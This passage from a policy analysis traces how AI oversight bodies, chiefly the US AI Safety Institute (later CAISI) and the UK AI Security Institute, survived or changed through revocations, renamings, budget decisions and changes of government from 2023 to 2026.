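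The first published test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AISI and its British counterpart examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and whether its safeguards held. Publicly known tricks for getting round the safeguards worked in most cases. The two institutes published the results four weeks after Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and two weeks after Trump won the election. The December test covered OpenAI's o1.

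### What was slow

The institute had no appropriation of its own for its first 129 days, and then received $10 million. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* compared this with the funding of institutes in the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore, and found that the United States had announced the least. The center was lobbying for more money, but its ranking can be checked against public budgets. Biden requested an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2025, including the AISI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. Congress never voted on a full budget for that year while he was in office, and funded the government through temporary extensions.

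Hiring was also slow. The AISI had about 30 employees after 446 days, or roughly two hires a month. Its budget may have limited hiring more than competition from private-sector salaries did. A budget of $10 million is about $333,000 for each of 30 employees, and that had to cover computing and all other expenses as well as pay. Buchanan told Axios in April 2024 that he no longer worried about persuading people to join the government and that agencies had been "flooded" with good applicants. He was speaking of the whole government and had reason to be positive about it, but the AISI did recruit Christiano and researchers from Stanford and MIT.

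Security clearances probably mattered less at the AISI than they would at an intelligence agency, because the AISI's main job was unclassified testing. The administration gave classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks to the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

Methods are harder to judge. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a July interview, Kelly said that even developers could not always explain their models' outputs and that new abilities kept surprising them. The AISI had just released guidance on preventing misuse, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, but it was still a draft. Yet the institute tested a model within 54 days of the two companies agreeing to give access. The unfinished methods did not delay this first test, although they surely limited what it could show.

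The remaining possible source of delay is the companies. Kelly said in the same interview that all the leading developers had committed to working with the institute on tests, but a month later only two signed agreements. The AISI could not compel them, so it could not have shortened this step by working harder. However, its senior staff were not in place until April, so it could hardly have used access to a model much earlier. Waiting for the companies' consent can therefore account for at most the 135 days between the April appointments and the August agreements, and some of that time went to preparing the institute.

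The AISI took 384 days to get from a press release to a published test, on a small budget, whereas supporters of the ratchet assume in their first argument that an oversight body needs years to become useful. A later government starting from nothing could in principle reach the same point well within one term, but it would then have an office of about 30 people who could test two companies' models for as long as those companies agreed.

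### Did the order create the institute?

Accounts conflict on whether Biden's executive order created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). SiliconANGLE's *US AI Safety Institute will have access to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2024) reported that Biden had set it up through the order. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote more loosely that it was created "in the wake of" the order. The Conference Board, a business research group, wrote in January 2025 that the institute dated from the same day as the order but had "a separate legal foundation".

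The Conference Board was right about the law, though it got the date wrong. Order 14110 assigns work to the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and never mentions an AI safety institute. It does create an AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee at the Department of Homeland Security, and the similar name probably added to the confusion. Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) two days after the order, saying that it was acting at Biden's direction and that the institute would support the duties the order had given the department. *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, accordingly treated this as a presidential instruction separate from the order.

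So the order supplied the tasks and political backing, and the department created the office under authority Congress had already given NIST. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 among the sources of that authority.

Revoking Order 14110 would therefore end its deadlines and reporting duties, along with the reason for some of the AISI's work, but closing the AISI would take a second decision. That decision would be easy to carry out because the department had set up the AISI separately from the order, by administrative choice alone. The Center for AI Policy warned that without a statute the institute's scope "could shift or even be eliminated" in the same way.

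On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. It directed Commerce to build "an enduring capability" for this testing and gave the AISI 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The White House called the memorandum the "formal charter" of the institute, which had then existed for 358 days.

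The charter was separate from the order, so revoking one left the other in force. But the next president could withdraw the charter just as easily, because it was also a presidential instruction. The 180 days would run out in April 2025, three months into a new term. Trump soon ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

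### The rule that came too late

Commerce collected the 2024 reports through a survey. Raimondo said in January 2024 that the survey required companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety results. A survey is quick because the department can send questions to particular companies without first writing a rule, but a later administration can stop sending the questions just as easily.

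In September 2024, about 315 days after the order, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required developers above the computing thresholds to report every quarter. The bureau took comments until 11 October, which left fewer than four months to answer them and issue a final rule.

Opposition made it harder to move quickly. Stanford HAI's tracker had already recorded resistance to the reporting duty from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. Some critics doubted that a law about supplying the national defence could authorise routine reporting on commercial software, and a final rule would have given them something to challenge in court.

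The Congressional Review Act made the delay more damaging. The next Congress could use the Act's fast procedure against any rule finished after about August 2024, so the safe period had ended before the bureau published its proposal. If the bureau had rushed out a final rule in December, Congress could have overturned it and blocked any similar rule. Leaving the proposal unfinished may have preserved more than finishing it at the last minute, because a later administration remained free to try again. It is unclear whether Biden's officials reasoned this way.

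A rule started in the order's first months could have avoided this. The administration began with the order because it was faster, and turned to rulemaking, which is more durable, when most of its time was gone.

### The bills of 2024

Two bills would have put the AISI's work into law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, from a bipartisan group led by Maria Cantwell, passed the Commerce Committee on 31 July 2024. The House science committee approved a narrower bill by Jay Obernolte, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, on 11 September. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Obernolte and others had also tried to establish and fund the institute through an appropriations bill, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

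Large AI companies wanted the institute written into law, and Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported in December that members of both parties wanted NIST's work to continue. But the bills came out of committee late in an election year, and Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to take over the Senate Commerce Committee, was a prominent critic of Biden's order. After the election, Republicans knew they would control both chambers and the White House within weeks, so they had little reason to settle the institute's future with Democrats in December.

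People who followed the institute saw the danger but disagreed about how serious it was. In *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law firm Covington cited AI orders and laws from Trump's first term as a reason to think some of Biden's approach might continue. The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to act so that nobody would have to rely on such guesses. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in Trump's White House, wanted to keep the institute and increase its funding. He argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that a government that closed it would quickly need another way to test dangerous capabilities, and he saw no point in replacing something that already existed.

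## What the revocation of January 2025 ended and what it left

Trump revoked Order 14110, Biden's executive order on AI, on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. He did so in Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to Trump's later order, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, published by the White House. The text of Order 14148 in the Federal Register (2025) justifies the revocations with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but gives no reason that concerns AI.

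The revocation cancelled the instructions in Order 14110 but not what agencies had already done to carry them out. Under Order 14179, which Trump issued on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025), three White House advisers had to review all of these actions and identify any that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If they could not finish immediately, they had to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the administration published on 23 July.

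The instruction about exemptions is relevant to the claim of unequal speeds because an agency that grants enough exemptions can get much of the effect of repealing a rule before the slow public procedure for repeal is over.

Trump left some of Biden's AI policy in place when he revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Two other Biden orders from that month, on AI data centres and on cybersecurity, were still in force two days later, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Trump revoked the data-centre order on 23 July, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A national emergency over cyberattacks, declared in a 2015 order that Order 14110 had amended, also stayed in effect, as Trump reported to Congress in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

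### What happened to each part

The table counts time from 20 January 2025. Its last row is an export rule, included because, unlike most of the other entries, it was a finished regulation.

| Component | Legal basis | Fate | Time to that fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training and safety tests | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended | Same day |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reporting | Draft regulation of September 2024 | Halted before it became final | Same day |
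| Guidance on the government's own use of AI | Two statutes (2020 and 2022) and Order 14110 | Replaced, with most requirements kept | 73 days |
| Duties to notify people and let them opt out | The 2024 guidance | Dropped | 73 days |
| Chief AI officers in agencies | Order 14110 and the 2024 guidance | Kept, with more emphasis on promoting AI | 73 days |
| Public inventories of government AI | Trump's Order 13960 (2020) and the 2022 statute | Kept | Not ended |
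| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary guidance of January 2023 | Kept | Not ended |
| NIST's supplement on generative AI | Voluntary guidance of July 2024, written under Order 14110 | Kept | Not ended |
| The AISI | Commerce Department decision, under NIST's existing powers | Renamed, with similar testing duties | 134 days |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Non-binding memoranda | Cooperation continued | Not ended |
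| AI diffusion rule (export controls) | Final regulation of January 2025 | Abandoned, but formal repeal unfinished in March 2026 | 112 days to the announcement |

Only the first two entries in the table ended at once. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the revocation halted the companies' duty to submit test results and the proposed rulemaking as of 20 January. These were a small share of the table, but they were the parts of the programme that made developers tell the government about their models, so their end was a large loss for anyone who wanted to oversee developers.

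Some of these parts could be restored faster than others. A later president could start questioning companies again within months if the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, is in force at the time. Restoring the rule would take longer because the government would have to repeat the public comment process, although it could reuse the old text.

The diffusion rule shows that a finished regulation can offer little protection once the agency that issued it opposes it. Commerce's export-control bureau issued the rule five days before Biden left office, adding controls on advanced AI models and expanding those on chips. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* listed it among the final rules based at least partly on Order 14110. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 12 May the bureau announced that it was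 rescinding the rule (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025) and told its officers not to enforce it.

The formal repeal was much slower. The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A former official told the Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. People who had seen the draft told her the new rule also seemed burdensome, which was the administration's own complaint about Biden's version. Ten months after the announcement, the government had neither completed the repeal nor agreed on a replacement, but companies had never had to comply with the original. The procedural protection described in *State Farm* delayed the rule's legal end but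 did not keep the rule in operation.

The revocation left NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks in place. NIST had published it in January 2023, nine months before Order 14110, so its status never depended on the order, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes. NIST wrote the supplement on generative AI under the order, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that it also survived. Neither document requires companies to do anything, so there was little pressure to remove them.

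### The replacement guidance of April 2025

The White House's Office of Management and Budget could not simply withdraw Biden's guidance on government AI, because Congress had required it to issue some. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the requirement to the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and Executive Order 14110. Revoking the order left the two acts in force. The office had already been working on the guidance before Biden signed the order, and it published a 26-page draft two days afterwards.

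The Office of Management and Budget issued the new guidance, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Order 14179. The Biden guidance stayed in force until then. Under the replacement, agencies must still test important AI systems before using them, assess their likely effects in writing, monitor their performance, and stop using systems that fall short. They must also publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, a schedule set by the 2020 statute.

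Friedler and Selbst found that the definition of AI, the basic structure of the requirements and the set of systems covered hardly changed between Biden's guidance and Trump's. Biden's had separate categories for systems that affect safety and systems that affect rights, while Trump's has a single "high-impact" category with largely the same contents. Friedler helped with the Biden guidance while working at the White House, so she has some stake in showing that it lasted. But both texts are public, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) came to the same conclusion. It also found that one requirement had become stricter, since agencies must now publicly disclose when they exempt a system from the rules.

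The inventories had the firmest support. Trump had ordered agencies to compile them in December 2020, Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later, and the Biden administration then carried it out. Neither Biden nor Trump has rescinded the 2020 order, which Friedler and Selbst describe as "hardened by the statute". Part of the order's strength came from the Democrats, who had put people and procedures in place by the time Trump returned.

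The chief AI officers had much less legal support. Order 13960 had called for agencies to name officials to coordinate their work on AI, but Biden created the post itself. By July 2024 at least 57 agencies had filled it, according to Brookings, and the 2025 guidance set a 60-day deadline for every agency to have one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) redefined the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". They still oversee compliance and can waive safeguards for a particular system, so the same official promotes an agency's AI and decides when its safeguards can be set aside. Biden's guidance had also called for them to encourage innovation, but the emphasis has since shifted toward promotion.

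Besides dropping notice and opt-out, the new guidance took out explicit discussion of equity and shortened the list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. The uses it removed include protecting voting systems and several in education, such as detecting cheating and influencing admissions. An agency may still have to treat such a system as high-impact if it meets the general definition, but the agency has to reach that conclusion itself.

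The replacement also gave agencies until April 2026 to document the safeguards that Biden's guidance had required by 1 December 2024. An agency that had missed the first deadline therefore gained 16 months. This delay is a loss of oversight even where the requirements are nearly identical, and a reader who compared only the two texts would miss it.

Critics doubted that the continuity meant much in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, which focused on how the government buys AI, described most of the change as a rejection of the earlier approach in favour of faster, cheaper buying. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper" but it was unclear how faithfully agencies would follow them. He worried particularly about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's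 cost-cutting group. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists observed that giving each agency more discretion had made consistent implementation harder.

Even full compliance would show little about the oversight of AI companies. Friedler and Selbst argue that a government needs documents of this kind to function, because someone has to turn general principles into instructions that many agencies can follow. An administration that wants agencies to use more AI has its own reasons to know which systems they run and whether those systems work, but it has no similar need to know how a company trained a commercial model.

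### From the AISI to CAISI

The revocation left the AISI's legal basis untouched, but the office had a difficult few months. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, about a year after her appointment, and later joined Anthropic, whose model the institute had tested. The government-wide hiring freeze Trump ordered on 20 January made departing staff harder to replace. The administration left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris AI summit in February, and the office narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*.

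In January most commentators were unsure about the institute's future. Cameron Kerry of Brookings told the IAPP that much of Biden's order resembled Trump's own first-term orders, and the April 2025 guidance confirmed his view. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official, feared that companies might resist working with safety institutes around the world. But in September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described continuing work with the American and British institutes to find weaknesses in their systems. Meyer made the firmest prediction of closure in February, when reports of layoffs made it seem reasonable. The prediction was wrong because the layoffs largely missed the office and Commerce decided to keep it.

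On 3 June 2025, 134 days after the revocation, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed the AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back and that they would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the AISI had never had the power to limit anyone.

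CAISI's duties were mostly unchanged. It would write voluntary guidelines, sign agreements with developers, and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The announcement put more emphasis on foreign systems, including backdoors in rivals' models, and told the center to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology abroad. An early draft, which Axios described in May, also left the responsibilities largely the same but would have kept the word "safety" in the name.

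People outside government mostly welcomed the result. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson supported the institute, so he had a reason to emphasise what remained. According to CIO Dive, two technology trade associations also welcomed the result, and one asked the administration to work with Congress to fund the center adequately.

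The number of people who left is much harder to establish. Commerce's statement in June gave no figure, and CIO Dive mentioned only "key staff departures" and proposed budget cuts at NIST, the much larger parent organisation. Kelly is the one clear case here of someone leaving for a company the office tested, so there is no basis for saying the companies absorbed the staff. In an office of about 30 people, a few departures could remove all the expertise in one field, such as biology, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

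The office clearly kept some of its skill, since CAISI published a test of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, nine months after the AISI's test of o1. It lost its director and an unknown number of others, but its methods and its access to the two companies largely survived, so it suffered only part of the quick loss assumed in the ratchet argument. The office may have lost much of a year's progress, but the revocation did not undo 446 days of building in one day.

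### Does the legal form decide what lasts?

Gaikwad and colleagues offer a general explanation for results like these, concluding that "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". Their paper mainly studies North Carolina and is based on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and on 49 documents, 31 of them from the state. They distinguish rules that let a government see its own AI systems from rules that give an affected person what they call recourse, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

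North Carolina has the first kind in force, through a governor's order and an internal framework that require state agencies to keep inventories and set up oversight teams. The framework also requires agencies to notify people whom their AI may affect, but it expressly gives those people no enforceable right. Procedures for challenging and correcting decisions are still only recommended. An executive can create an inventory alone, but an enforceable right usually requires a legislature to act. Several council members also mentioned a lack of staff.

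The paper then compares the United States, Canada and the European Union. In the United States, the inventories lasted, but the duties of notice and opt-out rested on a memorandum and disappeared with it. Canada's protections also rest on a directive that the executive can amend, because its proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025. The European Union put its protections into legislation, which took longer. Gaikwad and colleagues classify this legislation as durable, although the EU has since postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027.

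The American record only partly fits the theory that legal form explains which measures survive. Form helps explain why the company reports ended on the first day and why the Office of Management and Budget had to write new guidance. But the inventories are poor evidence that an executive measure can last by itself, because Congress has required them since 2022. The 2024 guidance is a bigger problem for the theory. Its duties all had the same legal form, yet some survived the replacement and others did not, so something other than form must explain the difference.

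The chief AI officers also had no statute of their own but outlasted the order that created them, and the AISI survived through an administrative decision. The diffusion rule had a stronger legal form than either, yet it was abandoned in practice before its first compliance date. The measures that survived were the ones the new administration had a use for. It wanted officials who would promote AI and an office that could test foreign models, but it did not want Biden's export controls.

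The legal form of an oversight measure still determines what a government must do to remove it and how long that takes. A future president could abolish the post of chief AI officer with a new memorandum. As long as the 2022 statute requires the inventories, the president could not lawfully end them alone, but could let agencies publish them late or leave out important systems.

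## Oversight bodies in other countries through changes of government, 2023 to 2026

The American institute was renamed after the governing party changed. Its duties remained similar, and it lost an unknown number of staff. Britain and South Korea have also changed governing party since they founded their institutes. Canada and Japan have changed prime ministers within the same party, while Australia founded its institute too recently to have had either change. No incoming government in these six countries has abolished its institute.

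The table also includes an older British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, because it declined without a change of governing party. The rows for Britain and the United States run to late 2026, and the other rows run to early 2026.

| Body and founding date | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Changes of party or leader since | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, November 2023 | Ministerial decision | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Conservative to Labour, July 2024; new Labour leader, July 2026 | New name and narrower remit in 2025; new parent department and more money in 2026; still testing |
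| UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, November 2018 | Ministerial decision | £9 million at launch | Three changes of Conservative prime minister | Lost its board in 2023 and its name in 2024; some projects continued |
| South Korean AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Part of a state research institute; a statute in force since January 2026 provides for it | About 30 staff planned | Conservative to liberal president, June 2025 | Kept its name and duties |
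| Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Ministerial decision | C$50 million over five years | New Liberal leader, March 2025 | Continued, although a separate AI bill lapsed |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Government decision; sits inside a public IT agency | A few dozen staff | New Liberal Democratic leaders, October 2024 and October 2025 | Continued, with a promise of expansion |
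| Australian AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Ministerial decision | A$29.9 million | None | Due to open in early 2026 |
| US institute, November 2023 | Commerce Department decision | $10 million a year; about 30 staff in January 2025 | Democratic to Republican, January 2025 | Two new names; still testing, but stopped publishing in 2026 |

### Britain's institute under two parties

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, gave it £100 million from the start, and chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the AI safety summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. The American institute dates from the same week but received its first money only months later.

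Sunak's ministers put the institute inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) without asking Parliament for a law. Labour could therefore have closed it by ministerial decision after winning the July 2024 election. But Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and it wanted a stronger institute. *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, soon told executives from Google, Microsoft and other companies about a coming AI bill. The bill would have made the institute an "arm's length" body, with some independence from ministers.

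Labour was willing to cancel other Conservative plans for AI. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the previous government had never set the money aside. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025. Labour therefore chose to keep the institute, which is unlikely to have survived just because the new government hadn't got round to AI spending.

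On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said its work "won't change", and UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, said the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had. But the institute's 2023 aims, which Jackson quotes, included "social harms like bias and misinformation". Either the institute had never done much about those harms, or its remit had shrunk.

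Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. He added a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told the institute to test models from any country. He also kept the most speculative of the 2023 concerns, the risk that AI models might cause harm without anyone misusing them.

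OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in an international policy database, dates the institute's renaming to January 2025 and attributes it to a broader mandate. The minister's documents contradict both the date and the reason. Anyone who uses such databases to compare countries could easily count a narrowed mandate as an expanded one.

### More money, but no statute

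The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at mid-2026 exchange rates. Transformer puts this at almost six times the American centre's budget, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts it at about eight times. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan to the centre's annual $10 million.

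Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, says that the British government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. At £66 million a year, that would last more than three and a half years, so it was probably meant to cover several years. The American centre depends on annual appropriations, which makes it harder to promise a specialist a job beyond the next budget.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article gives no timeframe for the spending, which would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years and nearly triple it if spent in one.

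The institute's legal authority has not grown with its budget. Labour never introduced the bill that Kyle had described. When an MP asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems. A member of the House of Lords pressed the minister again in a June 2026 debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The company may have fixed some of the weaknesses first, but the institute could not require it to.

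In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, responded in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her organisation has long campaigned for regulation, but her description fits what the government announced next. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 1 December, the prime minister asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with testing, but proposed no statute for it.

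### A new prime minister and a foreign request

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026 and immediately broke up DSIT, just over three years after Sunak had created it. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister. By mid-2026 the institute had changed its name and department but kept its functions, so Lewis would not have counted it as terminated.

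Dunlop called the break-up a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She noted that civil servants had only just recovered from creating the department, and that the AI minister's responsibilities were now split between two ministers. Ian Hogarth, still the AI institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He knows the staff better than most outside commentators, but he also had an interest in keeping the institute undisturbed.

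One small sign of strain appeared in the following weeks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, had asked in July for a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained in September that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm the request and had then offered a date when members were away. This is weak evidence of disruption, because an office can be slow to answer a letter for many reasons. But no statute governs the institute, so it has no statutory duty to report to Parliament.

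A more serious threat emerged in September 2026, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the report relied on two anonymous sources, one a senior US official. The institute confirmed part of the story when it wrote in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

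On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether the institute had regained access to the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute recovered at least part of its access within weeks, but a request from another government had come closer to stopping its work than either change of prime minister. A British statute would only partly protect against this, because Parliament can require companies to submit models they sell in Britain but cannot stop Washington from forbidding them to do so.

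By the end of November Burnham was relying on the AI Security Institute, which he had moved four months earlier. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. After a cyberattack on the government's welfare department, he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and cited his conversations with the institute. At his request, the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, in which its two directors had briefed him on the risks.

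### Why it survived

The British institute most likely survived because both main parties wanted it before power changed hands. Its leaders had also worked under governments of both parties. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was its director under Labour in 2026, and Hogarth remained chair under three prime ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advised the prime minister on AI. A new government that closed the institute would have lost advisers as well as a testing office.

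The institute also had few powers that could make it enemies. It could not fine a company or delay a product, and companies gave it access by agreement. When the government increased its funding in 2026, the technology trade association techUK called this a "welcome win" in *Budget Bytes* (2026), because it had asked for the increase. A trade association would be unlikely to lobby for a larger budget for an inspector that could stop its members' products from going on sale.

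The British institute may therefore have survived partly because it had so little power. The American record fits this, since Trump's revocation ended compulsory reporting but voluntary testing continued. In Britain, voluntary testing grew while the promised legislation never arrived. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of weak powers from that of useful expertise, and the British institute had both.

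### The body that faded under its own founders

Theresa May's Conservative government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to advise on data and AI. The government said it intended to give the centre a statutory basis but never did. The centre published a large review of bias in algorithmic decisions in 2020 and helped write a standard for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use.

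In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley Park summit, the government quietly disbanded the centre's advisory board. Ministers' attention had by then shifted from everyday harms to frontier models. In February 2024 the government, which the same party had led throughout, renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The centre lost its board shortly before its fifth anniversary, close to the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found American agencies most at risk of termination. One case adds little to their estimate, but it shows that even a body that nobody opposes can lose its position when ministers become interested in something else.

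Some of the centre's work continued after its name was dropped. The government made the disclosure standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. In 2025, Kyle wrote that his department was handling bias elsewhere and gave as his example the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition the centre had started. But the centre no longer had an independent board that could criticise how the government used its methods and projects.

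The two British bodies had the same legal form, so form cannot explain why one grew and the other shrank. Funding might explain it, since the centre started with £9 million and the taskforce with £100 million. But governments give more money to work they already consider important, and in 2023 ministers considered extreme risks more important than data ethics.

### South Korea, Canada, Japan and Australia

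South Korea had the most turbulent change of government of any country in the table. It opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, inside a state research institute for electronics. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed a general AI statute, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for the act.

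Lee Jae-myung, from the opposition Democratic Party, won the presidency in June 2025. He kept both the institute and the law, which took effect on schedule in January 2026. The law requires developers of the largest models to manage risks, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. It allows the minister to operate a safety institute but does not require it, so a later minister could probably let the institute shrink without breaking the law.

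Lee's government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. South Korea's statute survived a change of party, but it is a poor test of whether statutes can withstand hostile governments. Lee's party held the majority in the assembly that passed the law, so he had no reason to oppose it.

In 2022, the Canadian government proposed an AI and Data Act, which would have created a commissioner to help enforce duties on high-impact systems. In November 2024, it also launched an AI Safety Institute by ministerial decision, with C$50 million over five years. When Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, every unfinished bill lapsed, including the AI bill. The institute continued because it did not need a vote in Parliament.

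This shows a danger in waiting for a statute, since more than two years of parliamentary work was lost in a day without any action by opponents of AI regulation. It doesn't show that an administrative body is safer than a statutory one, because the bill had never become law. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and won the April election for the same Liberal Party. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and would not bring the old bill back whole. The Conservatives had led the polls by more than 20 points in January, so the institute came close to facing a change of governing party.

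Japan opened its institute in February 2024 and had two new prime ministers in the next two years, Shigeru Ishiba and then Sanae Takaichi. All three prime ministers in this period came from the Liberal Democratic Party, although Takaichi governed with a different coalition partner. A May 2025 law promotes AI and sets up a strategy office under the prime minister, but imposes no penalties on companies. In December 2025 Takaichi's cabinet adopted a plan that promised to strengthen the institute. The changes of leader did the institute no visible harm, but none of the three had campaigned against their predecessor's AI policy.

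In September 2024, Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Two months later, the country joined the international network of AI safety institutes. Anthony Albanese's Labor government was re-elected in May 2025, but Husic lost his cabinet post when his own faction of the party withdrew its support for him. A year after joining the network, the government announced that it would fund an advisory institute of its own, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory safeguards Husic had proposed.

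### Legal form, party consensus or budget

Only three of these institutes have faced a change of governing party. All three still existed afterwards, but this is weak evidence that such institutes are safe from closure. If each incoming party had an even chance of closing its institute, all three would still survive one time in eight. Because none closed, these cases also can't be used to identify what helps an institute survive.

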